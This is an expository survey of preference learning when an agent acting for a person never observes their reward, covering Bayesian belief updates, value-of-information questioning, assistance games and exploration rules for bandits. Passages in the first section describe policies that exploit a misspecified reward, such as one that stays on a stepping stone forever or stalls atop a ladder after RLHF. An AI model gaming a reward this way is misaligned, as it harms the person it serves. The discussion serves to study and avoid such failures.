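# Learning a Person's Hidden Preferences While Acting for Them

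## What does it mean to learn a preference that cannot be seen?

Preference learning is the study of how a system that acts for someone can work out what that person wants. It belongs partly to artificial intelligence and partly to decision theory, and its applications include film recommendation, desktop software, household robots, and medical advice. In all of these, the system starts without a full description of the person's preferences. It has to infer them from evidence such as the person's answers to questions, choices, corrections, ratings, and what they let pass without comment. It often has to act before its inferences are reliable.

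The *agent* is the system, and the *person* is the human it serves. The agent doesn't know the *preference parameter*, θ, which determines how much the person values each outcome. The size of θ varies widely. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a toy problem in which θ is a single number between 0 and 1 that represents how much someone wants paperclips relative to staples. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) studies advice on prenatal testing, where θ has to cover more than 70 possible outcomes.

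### Rewards in view and rewards out of view

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. The simplest case is the *bandit*, a repeated choice among fixed options whose average rewards are unknown at the start, like a row of slot machines. Even here the system faces a trade-off. *Exploration* means choosing an action partly for what it will reveal, and the system loses reward whenever a more familiar option would have given more. But the system sees the reward after every choice, so each action gives information about its own value.

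A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, adds a changing situation. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a rule that gives the probability of each possible next state. It is called "Markov" because that probability depends only on the present state and action.

Now suppose the reward depends on θ. The agent acts for the person but never observes how much the person benefits. That benefit is an *unobserved reward*, and it still counts in full towards the agent's goal. The agent could repeat an action a thousand times and learn nothing about whether it was good, unless the person did something in response. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), for instance, a robot sees which options a person picks but never the rewards from those picks. The predictor in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues,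 2026) has the same limitation, and the paper gives the example of a film recommender that sees what people watch.

Some rewards are easy to write down. In chess, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for every other position. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) contrasts chess with a harder case, where a small error in the written reward leads to a terrible result. The agent can stay in an ordinary state with reward 0, or pass through a stepping stone with reward −1 to reach a goal worth a large amount M, after which it spends a very long time back in the ordinary state. Suppose someone writes down a reward of M/20 for the stepping stone because it leads to the goal. If M is large enough and the wait long enough, the policy that earns the most written reward stays on the stepping stone forever. The person's true reward is then −1 at every step, the worst possible result in this example.

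Because θ is hidden, the natural model is a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), in which the agent cannot see part of the state and gets only observations that carry information about it. The agent keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the possible values of θ, and updates it with each observation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied cooperative games in which the person knows θ and both sides share the person's reward. They proved that some optimal pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the agent's belief, so the agent does not need to remember how it reached that belief.

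Researchers usually score such an agent by its *regret*, the total benefit lost compared with always taking the best action. In a bandit played for T rounds, regret is T times the value of the best option, minus the total value of the options taken. A researcher running a simulation knows θ and can compute this, but the agent can't, because it sees neither the benefit it delivered nor the benefit it missed. Regret can also be measured for the person and assistant together. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues compare what the two achieve with what the best joint plan would have achieved in hindsight.

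### Where the problem came from

Three lines of research arrived at this problem, more or less separately.

Preference elicitation came out of decision analysis, where an adviser needs a client's utilities before recommending anything. Clinicians often avoided this step by using one "universal" utility function for all patients, and Chajewska and colleagues trace the blanket recommendation of prenatal testing for women over 35 to that habit. Their analysis showed that the best choice depended heavily on how a woman felt about miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. But asking for all her utilities was impractical, because the standard question, "would you take a pill that cures you with probability p and otherwise kills you painlessly?", must be repeated for different values of p and for each outcome. They therefore treated the utilities as random variables, took a starting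 distribution from databases of other people's answers, and updated it with each of the patient's replies.

*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) models preference elicitation as a partially observable Markov decision process. The hidden state is the person's utility function, which never changes. The agent can make queries, which yield information but take time and mental effort, or make a final decision, which ends the process. A query is worthwhile if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the time and effort it takes.

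Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and two years later *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, by Ng and Russell, defined it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The agent watches someone act and looks for a reward that would make those actions the best ones available, though usually many rewards fit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues caution that a robot watching a person every morning should learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself.

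The third line of work, assistive planning, does not separate watching from helping. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes a person who chooses a goal, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and starts working towards it. The assistant sees the surroundings and every action the person takes, but not the goal. The two take turns, and on its turn the assistant may help or do nothing. Formally, this is a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden.

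### Two meals and a noisy answer

For example, an agent might pick one of two meals, A or B, for the same person each evening. The preferred meal is worth 1 to the person and the other is worth 0, but the agent never sees these values. θ is either "prefers A" or "prefers B", so the agent's belief is one number, the probability that the person prefers A. It starts at 0.7, perhaps because seven in ten similar people prefer A.

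Without further evidence, the agent can do no better than serve A every night. This causes no regret for 70% of such people, but for the rest regret grows by 1 every evening without limit. The agent cannot learn which kind of person it has, no matter how many dinners it serves.

Suppose it asks. To use the answer it needs a *human model*, an assumption about how a person with given preferences will act or reply. The usual one is that people are *noisily rational*: they choose better options more often than worse ones, with errors of a specified form. If the person values the meals at uA and uB,

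P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(uA − uB)))

β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they pick either option with equal probability, and when β is large they almost always pick the better one. If the options have values 1 and 0 and the person picks the better one 80% of the time, β is ln 4, about 1.39, since exp(−ln 4) = 1/4 and 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8.

The formula makes errors more likely when the options are closer in value. Had the meals been worth 1 and 0.5, the same β would give the right answer only two times in three. This seems realistic, since Chajewska and colleagues remark that people's answers are least reliable when they are nearly indifferent. Boutilier instead assumes, for simplicity, a fixed error rate for each type of question, regardless of how close the options are in value. With two meals at fixed values, the two assumptions are equivalent.

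After hearing an answer, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each preference. It multiplies the prior probability of each preference by the probability that someone with that preference would give that answer, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

- After the answer "A": 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for "prefers A" and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for "prefers B". The belief becomes 0.56/0.62, or about 0.90.
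- After the answer "B": 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 against 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The belief becomes 0.14/0.38, or about 0.37.

The agent starts with odds of 7 to 3. Each "A" multiplies the odds by exp(β) = 4, and each "B" divides them by 4, so an "A" followed by a "B" returns the belief to 0.70. A single "B" lowers the belief below one half, so the agent should switch meals, though with little confidence.

It matters that β is finite because people sometimes misspeak. If the agent treated people as perfectly rational, its belief would drop to 0 after one "B", even if the person said it by mistake, and by Bayes' rule no later evidence could raise it again.

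### What counts as evidence

Spoken answers are only one source. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, observed that the same formula can cover nearly everything a person does, provided the agent can answer two questions. What else could the person have done? And what behaviour by the agent does each of those options amount to? For the two meals, the main kinds of evidence look like this:

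| Evidence | What the person does | What the person could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | gives tonight's meal four stars | given any other score |
| Comparison | answers "A" to "A or B?" | answered "B" |
| Choice | cooks A on the agent's night off | cooked anything else in the house |
| Correction | changes part of the meal | made a different change, or none |
| Silence | eats without comment | sent the meal back |

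The agent knows the alternatives for certain only in the comparison, because it supplied them. Elsewhere it has to guess, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference. For example, someone who cooks A because the ingredients for B have run out has not revealed which of the two they prefer.

The idea applies even to the off switch. A person who switches a robot off could have done nothing and let it complete its planned path. Switching it off makes it stand still after the part it has already completed. The robot can therefore infer that the person preferred this shortened path to the full one. By the same logic, leaving the robot on is weak evidence that the person favors the plan.

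How strongly silence suggests a preference depends on how unpleasant it is to object. Suppose that sending back meal A brings meal B, but the awkwardness takes away half a point. Someone who prefers A gets 1 by eating it and −0.5 by sending it back, and so stays silent with probability 8/9. Someone who prefers B gets 0 by eating and 0.5 by objecting, and stays silent with probability 1/3. One silent dinner then raises the agent's belief that the person prefers A from 0.70 to 0.86, a little less than a spoken "A" would. A complaint lowers it to 0.28, a larger change than a spoken "B" would cause, because the person complained despite the awkwardness. After five silent dinners the belief passes 0.99, so if the person was only being polite, the agent is nearly certain without good evidence.

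An assistant can learn a preference from a person's inaction, at least in simple settings. In the grid-world experiments of *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), an assistant had to discover which of two classes of object its partner wanted, and in one case it learned this from the partner staying still.

Numerical ratings fit the scheme least well. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) fits predicted rewards directly to people's scores by minimising squared error. It keeps the choice formula for comparisons, corrections and demonstrations, treating each demonstration as preferred to random behaviour.

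### Learning first, or learning while acting

The best-known use of these ideas is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which developers use to fit language models to human preferences. In the standard version, described in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), a pretrained model produces two outputs for the same prompt and a human evaluator picks the better one. Developers collect many such pairs and train a second network, the reward model, to score each output. They assume that the evaluator prefers output 1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r1 − r2))), where r1 and r2 are the scores. This is the meal formula with β absorbed into the scale of the scores, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses its older name, the Bradley–Terry model. Training adjusts the reward model to make the evaluators' actual choices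 as probable as possible. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to earn high scores while keeping it close to the original model.

RLHF in effect converts the hidden-reward problem back into the ordinary one. During the last stage the learner sees a reward after every output, but that reward is an estimate. In the simplest version the estimate is never updated, so its mistakes remain. Van Roy recounts a case from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. People compared short clips of play, and the reward model treated each choice as a judgement of the reward collected within the clip. But people judging a clip also care about where it is heading. The trained policy climbed to the top of the ladder and stalled there. More optimisation against the learned reward would not have helped, because the model of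 how people choose was wrong. Developers can repeat the loop, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes, by gathering new comparisons on the improved model's outputs and refitting the reward model. This makes learning and acting less separate but does not remove the division between them.

A much more ambitious plan once relied on the same two-stage pattern. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by Chan, describes what it calls a very naive sketch of an alignment strategy. The strategy was to run inverse reinforcement learning on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, recover a reward function for human values, and train an AI to maximise it.

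The alternative is for the agent to keep updating its belief about the person's preferences while it acts. Van Roy gives the example of King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched should turn to gold also applied to his food and his daughter. A genie that was uncertain about the king's preferences could have asked first, "are you really sure? even food?" The question is useful because the genie is about to grant a wish that would turn the king's food to gold. An agent that finishes learning before it acts can't use its upcoming actions to judge which gaps in its knowledge matter. *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) criticizes earlier methods on these grounds, because the needs of the later, automated phase had no influence on what the agent asked in the first. In the example of the two meals, an agent that learns as it acts can serve A tonight, note the silence,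 and ask on Thursday if it is still unsure.

An agent that learns a person's preferences while acting for them has no practice period in which mistakes are harmless. It acts before it fully knows what the person wants, and the person has to live with the results. How much this matters depends on whether the person can step in. The same paper points out that an agent acting on its own under uncertainty has to be more cautious than one that only gives advice, because a person can turn down bad advice.

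## When should the agent ask, and when should it act?

A question takes up the person's time and attention, so the agent should ask it only if the answer could lead to a better action. The *value of information* puts a number on this. It is the expected benefit of the best action once the answer is in, averaged over the answers the person might give, minus the expected benefit of the best action available now:

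VOI(q) = Σ P(r) × max E[u(a) | r] − max E[u(a)]

Here q is the question, r is a possible answer, a is an action, and u(a) is that action's value to the person. The sum is over answers, and each maximum is over actions. The agent can compute all of this from its belief and its human model before the person says anything.

### What one answer is worth

In the two-meal example, the agent believes with probability 0.7 that the person prefers A, and the person's answers are right 80% of the time. If the agent acts at once, it serves A, which is worth 0.70 an evening on average. If it asks first, it serves whichever meal the person names, because a single "B" is enough to change its choice. The person names the right meal 80% of the time, so the average rises to 0.80, and asking is worth 0.10 an evening.

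Knowing the person's preference gains 0.10 of a good dinner per evening, which may not justify interrupting them for one evening's benefit. The agent can use the answer for as long as the preference lasts, though, and over ten evenings the gain adds up to 1.0. If answering is as bad for the person as losing half a good dinner, the agent should ask when ten evenings remain but not when only three do, because the total gain would then be 0.30. When asking is justified, the agent should do it right away, since each evening of delay loses 0.10.

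The value of asking depends on what the agent already believes. If the agent thinks the person wants its favoured meal with probability below 0.8, an answer this reliable is worth 0.8 minus that probability, which is 0.30 at even odds. At 0.8 or above, the answer is worth nothing, because the agent would serve the favoured meal whatever the person said. After one "A", the probability of meal A rises to 0.90, so a second question gains nothing by this measure. After one "B", the agent favours meal B with probability 0.63, and a second question is worth 0.17 an evening, more than the first was.

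*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states the general condition that an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the agent's belief, what the agent is authorised to do, or the value of its later actions. Authorisation matters because an agent may be almost certain that someone wants a flight booked and still need permission to spend the money. Asking is then useful even if the answer reveals nothing new about θ.

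### When no single answer is enough

A *myopic* agent applies the formula to one question at a time. It asks the best question if the value exceeds the burden of asking, and otherwise it acts. Chajewska and colleagues chose questions for their patients this way. The method takes little computation, but it fails when no single answer could change the agent's choice and several answers together could.

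Suppose the belief starts at 0.9 instead of 0.7. A "B" lowers it only to 0.69, so the agent serves A whatever it hears, and one question is worth nothing. Two questions are worth something, as the probabilities show:

| Answers | Person prefers A | Person prefers B | Agent serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" twice | 0.576 | 0.004 | A |
| One of each | 0.288 | 0.032 | A |
| "B" twice | 0.036 | 0.064 | B |

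Serving the likelier meal in each row is worth 0.576 + 0.288 + 0.064 = 0.928, which is 0.028 better than acting at once. The agent can get this gain without always asking twice. If the person first says "A", it stops, because a second answer could not change which meal it serves. It asks again only after a "B", which happens 26% of the time, so it asks 1.26 questions on average. Over a hundred evenings this plan gains 2.8 dinners, so it is worthwhile as long as each question takes away less than about 2.2 dinners' worth of value. The myopic agent would not ask even if a question took away only a thousandth of a dinner's worth.

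This calculation assumes that errors in the person's two answers are independent. If they misheard the question and would mishear it again, the second "B" provides no further evidence of what they prefer.

The loss can be much larger than 0.028. Boutilier constructed a case with seven outcomes, six of them arranged in a ring. The person loves two neighbouring outcomes in the ring and dislikes the other four, but the agent doesn't know which two the person loves. It can choose a gamble that gives either of two neighbours with equal probability, or take the seventh outcome, which is safe and worth about 0.75. With no information, each gamble is worth 0.35. If the agent learns that the person loves outcome 6, the other favourite could be 5 or 1, so the best gamble is worth 0.725, just below the safe option. A myopic agent therefore asks nothing and takes the safe option. But a second answer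 can identify the pair, and the right gamble is then worth 0.95. Boutilier's planner asked two or three questions, each reducing the final value by 0.02, and then chose the right gamble.

### Asking and acting as one plan

That planner uses Boutilier's POMDP to weigh whole sequences of questions. For any belief b, the value V(b) is the larger of two quantities:

- the expected benefit of the best decision the agent could make now;
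- the best value, over all questions q, of −c(q) + γ Σ P(r) V(b after r).

Here c(q) is the cost of the question and γ is a discount factor, slightly below 1 if delay matters. The V on the right-hand side is the value of having the updated belief and being free to ask again, whereas a myopic agent would use the value of deciding immediately after the answer. With the meals at a belief of 0.9, the first question has value because the agent can ask again. A "B" leads to a belief of 0.69, at which a second question is well worth asking.

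The formula also says when to stop. The agent makes its decision once no further line of questioning is worth its cost.

Solving it exactly takes a lot of computation because the agent needs V for every belief it might reach. With 20 yes-or-no questions, there are more than 100 million possible sequences of five questions and answers. Boutilier's problem was harder still because his questions involved gambles whose probability could take any value between 0 and 1, and the agent's beliefs covered a continuous range of utilities. Each answer could also double the number of pieces needed to describe the belief.

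He therefore approximated the value of each type of question with a quadratic function, fitted in advance. With four outcomes and six decisions, the fitting took over three hours on a 933 MHz computer. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, each step of the main computation took nearly eight times as long. After the fitting, choosing the next move took a few hundredths of a second. But the approximation was loose, and the resulting agent often got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. Faster computers have shortened the computation, but the number of possible conversations still grows exponentially with their length. In practice, designers choose between a myopic rule that misses useful sequences of questions and a planner that evaluates them only approximately.

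### Which question to ask

A robot that learns from comparisons may have hundreds of thousands of possible questions. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) had the system compose its own questions. It showed the person two trajectories of a car driving among other cars and asked which was better. Each answer makes some values of θ less plausible, and the system looked for the pair of trajectories whose answer would remove the most "volume" from the remaining hypotheses. The researchers gave a bound on the number of rounds needed. In driving simulations, their method reached the desired reward faster than methods that did not choose their questions.

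*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that volume removal always gives the highest possible score to a question with identical options, even though the answer reveals nothing. The score is the expected volume removed, which for a question with two answers is 1 minus the sum of their squared probabilities. In the meal example, at a belief of 0.7, "A or B?" gets answers with probabilities 0.62 and 0.38, so it scores 0.47. "A or A?" gets each answer half the time and scores 0.50, because the rule favours questions whose answers are hard to predict. The paper concluded that the method had worked in practice only because the search for the best question kept stopping at other, more useful ones.

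The options in a question can differ and still be too similar for most people to tell apart. Suppose a robot is learning how fast to move and assigns equal probability to every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal splits that range in half, so the robot asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second.

Bıyık and colleagues used *information gain* instead:

information gain = H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer | θ)

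H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the agent's uncertainty about what the person will say. The subtracted term is how unsure the person would be, given their actual preferences. So a good question has an answer that the agent can't predict but the person can easily give. "A or A?" scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits, while "A or B?" scores 0.96 − 0.72 = 0.24 bits.

In simulations of four tasks, including driving and a robot arm reaching among obstacles, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning and fewer wrong answers. The researchers also ran studies with 15 people on two simulated tasks and 12 people on a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced which. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks, and in the two simulated tasks they also preferred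 the behaviour learned from those answers. The samples are small, but the results fit the theory well, and the theory needs only the same noisily rational human model that the agent uses to interpret the answers.

A question can provide information about θ without helping the person. At a belief of 0.9, asking "A or B?" gains 0.10 bits, but a single answer cannot improve the choice of dinner. When θ is large, an agent can ask many questions about parts of it that no available action depends on. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) cites earlier work that found objectives based mainly on parameter uncertainty can be suboptimal, and that chose questions by regret instead.

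The difference also affects when to stop asking. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for the person's effort from each question's information gain, and prove that the robot should stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. Looking one step ahead is safer here than with the meals because information has diminishing returns. On average, a question adds no more information after another answer than before it, whereas value to a decision can jump, as it does between the first "B" and the second. But the subtraction needs an exchange rate between bits and effort, which the theory doesn't provide. In their stopping test, the researchers set the size of the penalty using simulated users. An agent that measures questions by their value to the decision avoids this problem because it can measure benefits and effort in the same units.

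### Choosing the moment

Most of this work assumes that the agent asks its questions before it starts acting. Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, built an agent that also decides when to interrupt the person with a question. In their main test, it drives a simulated car on a crowded highway. Before interacting with anyone, it learns how to drive for many possible values of θ, which differ in preferred lane, speed, acceleration, and following distance. On the road, it keeps a belief over these values. At each step, it considers pairs of actions it could ask about, such as "slow down or move right?", and estimates how much the answer would improve its next action. If the estimated improvement for the best pair exceeds a threshold, it asks about that pair.

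In one example, the car is stuck behind a slower one with no room on the left. An aggressive driver would overtake on the right, and a cautious one would brake. The agent asks because it doesn't know which kind of driver it is serving, and the two would want different actions here. On an empty road, it might be just as unsure about the driver but have no reason to ask.

The estimate relies on two shortcuts. The agent values each action as if it will know θ from the next step onwards, which is too optimistic, and each question as if it will never ask another, which is too pessimistic. Myers and colleagues argue that these errors partly cancel, because where drivers would later disagree, the agent will probably ask and find out. They report that the estimate works well in their experiments and leave the theoretical analysis to future work.

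They compared this agent with one that asked at random times and one that asked whenever it was very uncertain how good its best action was. Twenty-two people drove five times with each agent, in random order and without knowing which was which.

| Measure | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Asked at the important points" (1–7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| "Drove the way I wanted" (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |
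| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| Time in preferred lane | 56% | 51% | 47% |
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Same question on consecutive steps | 0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

The most revealing result is in the last row, where most of the uncertainty-driven agent's questions repeated the one it had just asked. It kept asking because it was still uncertain, whether or not another answer would help.

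The other results are more mixed. People rated the value-of-information agent significantly higher than the random one on every question, but against the uncertainty-driven agent, only its rating for important points was significantly better. The lane figures differ by less than their margins of error. The study also provides little evidence about how many questions an agent should ask. The researchers had tuned the agents in simulation to ask similar numbers, and they recommend choosing a threshold that produces the desired number. The experiment therefore supports using a given number of interruptions at the moments when they matter, but it doesn't show how much an interruption burdens a driver. The researchers also assumed that people answer immediately, which they acknowledge may not hold in city traffic.

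### Making the crust before asking about the filling

In Boutilier's model, the first real decision ends the process. But most assistance involves many actions, and the agent can take some of them before asking its question. Rohin Shah and colleagues made this point in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), which builds on the assistance models of Fern and colleagues and of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Shah explained the argument in an interview on the podcast TalkRL.

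His example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. She might want apple, blueberry, or cherry, so if the robot guesses, it will probably be wrong. But all three pies need the same crust, so the robot can make the crust now, ask Alice about the filling when she gets home, and then finish the pie. Making the crust is the right action for every θ on the robot's list, but the right filling depends on θ, so the robot waits to ask.

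A two-stage system, with one module for learning and another for acting, cannot form this plan. The acting module can account for the remaining uncertainty, for instance by avoiding the worst case, but it cannot plan around an answer that it will get later. Shah says that alternating between the modules, with ten steps of learning and then ten of acting, doesn't solve the problem, because neither module can reason about what the other will do. The advantage comes from mixing communication with action, since an assistant that must finish all its communication before it acts is equivalent to a reward learner.

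Combining learning with acting also keeps the agent's questions relevant. A robot whose only aim is to learn Alice's preferences, θ, might ask when she wants dinner, what colour she would paint her house, and where she would hide if aliens landed. An assistant that also acts for her can leave a question about an unlikely situation until that situation seems likely.

The agent can also learn without asking. While a robot loads the dishwasher, for example, it may see Alice collecting ingredients for a pie and fetch the mixing bowl. A two-stage learner, which observes first and acts later, could watch her bake this pie and help only with the next one.

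Shah separates how developers train a system from how it behaves afterwards, and says that training with human feedback could produce either kind of agent. So none of this is an argument against training systems that way.

The robot treats making the crust as safe only because every pie it has considered uses the same one. If Alice has stopped eating wheat and no θ on the list allows for that, the robot will make the crust with complete confidence. Learning while acting can't correct this, because the possibility is missing from the robot's belief. Postponing a question is also risky because the person may be harder to reach when the answer matters. If Alice is about to leave for the weekend, the robot should ask about the filling before she goes, even if it hasn't made the crust yet.

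The comparison is also between ideal agents. Shah says the paper uses mathematics to examine whether the optimal agent does what people want, not how to build one. An optimal assistant would have to update a probability for every reward function Alice might have, which is computationally intractable for the same reasons as in Boutilier's problem. The argument is a strong reason to want an agent that plans around future answers, but it doesn't settle whether a rough approximation to that agent would serve Alice better than a carefully built two-stage system.

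### Letting the person correct a mistake

Newer work mostly returns to one-step calculations but includes more in them. In *Value of Information* (2026), the agent subtracts a fixed penalty from the value of each question. It asks the question with the highest net value if that value is positive, and otherwise commits to an action. This handles differences in stakes well, but with the meals at 0.9 the agent would serve A without asking, like any other myopic agent.

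*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds an alternative to asking, in which the agent acts and lets the person correct it. The agent samples possible intentions from its belief about what the person wants, simulates the answer or correction each would produce, and compares the expected results. An action is therefore valuable both for its direct benefit and for what the person's reaction reveals about their intention.

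The choice between asking and acting can be close, as in the meal example. Suppose the agent serves A without asking, and on the first evening the person can send it back for B, with the same half-point of awkwardness and the same chances of staying silent as before. The first evening is then worth 0.68, including the awkwardness. If the agent switches to B after a complaint and otherwise stays with A, each later evening is worth 0.82, for a total of about 8.1 over ten evenings. Asking first gives 8.0 minus a penalty for the question, so here the agent does better by serving A and seeing whether the person sends it back.

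But this holds only if the person is willing to complain. If they are too polite to send anything back, ten evenings of A are worth 7.0 on average, and asking would have been better by one point, minus the burden of the question. The case for asking is even stronger when a correction would come too late to undo the harm, as with a non-refundable ticket.

The ten evenings also show why an agent may ask about something that makes little difference today. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) applies this to web agents that handle a series of tasks for the same user. The user makes the effort of answering a question once, and the answer helps with every later task that needs it. For each gap in what it knows, the agent asks, defers, or skips, with a limit on how much it can ask in one interaction. When weighing a question, it also subtracts a penalty for the risk of disclosing personal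 information. In the paper's example, the agent asks about a seat preference. It defers a question about dining because restaurant tasks are rare, and one about hotel budgets because the seat question has used up the limit. It skips a question about politics, which the user has already refused to answer.

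## Which exploration rules work when the reward is never observed?

Planning over every possible conversation takes too much computation, so researchers who study bandits mostly rely on simple exploration rules, which pick the next action from the agent's current belief without looking many steps ahead. Regret provably grows slowly under some of these rules, but the proofs assume the agent sees its reward after each choice. *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling* (Jeon and Van Roy, 2024) examines which rules still work when the agent never sees a reward and is penalized for every question.

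### A bandit where every question uses up a turn

The problem is a bandit with N arms, or options. Pulling arm a produces outcome 1 with probability φa and outcome 0 otherwise. The person's preference for that arm is a number θa between 0 and 1. The reward is θa after outcome 1 and 1 − θa after outcome 0. The agent sees the outcome but never the reward. Instead of pulling an arm, the agent can use its turn to query the person about one arm. The person answers "1" with probability θa, and the reward for that turn is −1. There is one query for each arm, so the agent has K = 2N actions.

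The agent starts out knowing neither φ, which describes the world, nor θ, which describes the person. Each value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Jeon and Van Roy criticise the cooperative games of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues for assuming that both players already know how the world works.

Averaged over outcomes, an arm is worth

φθ + (1 − φ)(1 − θ) = 1/2 + 2(φ − 1/2)(θ − 1/2)

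An arm with φ = 0.9 is worth 0.82 to someone with θ = 0.9 and 0.18 to someone with θ = 0.1. An arm with φ = 1/2 is worth 0.5 to everyone. If the agent knew every φ exactly but had never asked a question, it would still expect 0.5 from every arm, because θ averages 1/2.

With 16 arms, the best arm is worth about 0.80 on average, so an agent that never asks loses about 0.30 a turn. Its regret is *linear*, meaning it grows in proportion to the number of turns, T. In ordinary bandits, good rules keep regret to the order of √(KT), where K is the number of arms, so the average loss per turn falls towards zero.

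### Rules whose losses never shrink

The simplest remedy is to ask on a schedule, but the agent then keeps adding to its regret however much it already knows. Every arm is worth at least 0, so each question adds at least 1 to regret, and about 1.8 on average with 16 arms. An agent that asks once every hundred turns therefore loses an average of at least 0.01 a turn on questions alone. Jeon and Van Roy prove that regret grows linearly for any agent that keeps a fixed chance of asking within every stretch of a given number of turns.

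An *ε-greedy* agent usually takes the action that looks best but, with a small probability ε, picks an action at random. Half the actions here are queries, so with 16 arms and ε = 0.1, the agent makes a random query on 5% of turns and pulls a random arm on another 5%. It loses about 0.1 a turn as a result, even after it has found the best arm. The proof requires the chance of each action to stay above a fixed minimum, so it doesn't cover an agent that lowers ε over time.

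An *explore-then-exploit* agent gathers information for the first τ turns and then always takes the arm that looks best. Its regret is linear because it stops learning while it may still be wrong. Suppose the agent with two meals asks 11 questions and then serves the favoured meal forever. If each answer is right 80% of the time, the majority is wrong for about 1.2% of people, who then get the wrong dinner every night. Averaged over everyone, that is about 117 wrong dinners in 10,000 evenings. Asking more questions makes regret grow more slowly, but the growth is still linear.

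Jeon and Van Roy see the same pattern in how companies adjust language models to human preferences before release. However, their proof holds τ fixed while T grows, so it doesn't cover an agent that knows T and could explore for longer when it has longer to serve.

### Why Thompson sampling never asks

*Thompson sampling* picks each action with the probability that it is the best. To do this, the agent draws one set of values from its belief and takes the action that would be best if those values were true. This works well in ordinary bandits because the agent keeps trying an arm for as long as it might be the best, and each try reveals something about the arm's value.

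A query always gives a reward of −1 and every arm gives at least 0, so a query is never the best action. The agent starts with this information, so it never queries. *Upper confidence bound* rules, which take the action with the highest plausible value, have the same flaw.

Jeon and Van Roy state that the agent then pulls arms uniformly at random. This holds on the first turn, and on every turn when there are two arms, but not in general. Suppose there are three arms and the agent has learned that their φ values are 0.5, 1 and 1. The arm at 0.5 is worth exactly 0.5, while the others could be worth anything from 0 to 1. Thompson sampling picks the arm at 0.5 a quarter of the time and each of the others three-eighths of the time. The regret is still linear, because every arm is worth 0.5 on average to an agent that has no answers.

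In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) noticed the problem in bandits where the agent can pay to see its reward. Paying always looks worse than not paying, by exactly the fee, so an agent can't use Thompson sampling or optimism to decide when to pay. Their solution was to use a standard bandit rule to choose the arm and a separate rule to decide whether to pay.

### Weighing regret against information

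*Information-directed sampling* makes both decisions at once. Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed it for bandits in general. On each turn, the agent considers different ways of randomising over its actions and computes the *information ratio* for each:

Γ = (expected regret this turn)² / (expected information gained this turn)

It then uses the probabilities that make Γ smallest. The best mixture never needs more than two actions.

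Russo and Van Roy counted information about which action is best, whereas Jeon and Van Roy count information about all of φ and θ. The change matters at the start, when no single outcome or answer changes the odds on which arm is best. If the person answers "1" about an arm, for example, they probably like outcome 1, but the agent doesn't yet know whether that arm tends to produce it. By the original measure, every first move would therefore gain no information, and a myopic agent gets stuck in the same way.

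To see how the rule decides when to ask, suppose the best-looking arm has expected regret δ, and the agent has pulled it so often that another pull would reveal almost nothing. Asking instead would add D to the regret of the turn and bring information g. If the agent asks with probability p, then

Γ = (δ + pD)² / (pg)

This is smallest when p = δ/D. The agent then loses as much on questions, pD, as it expects to lose through mistakes, δ. When δ is 0.3 a turn, D is about 1.5 and the agent asks on one turn in five. When δ has fallen to 0.018, D is about 1.8 and the agent asks on one turn in a hundred. It never stops asking while it might still be wrong.

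The rule is worse at choosing what to ask. Every query has the same reward, so the ratio is smallest for the query that gives the most information, usually the one the agent has asked least. The agent will even ask about an arm that it knows has φ = 1/2, although the person's preference for that arm makes no difference to the arm's value. This is the weakness of choosing questions by information gain alone. Russo and Van Roy's measure would score such a question at zero.

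### What the proof and the simulation establish

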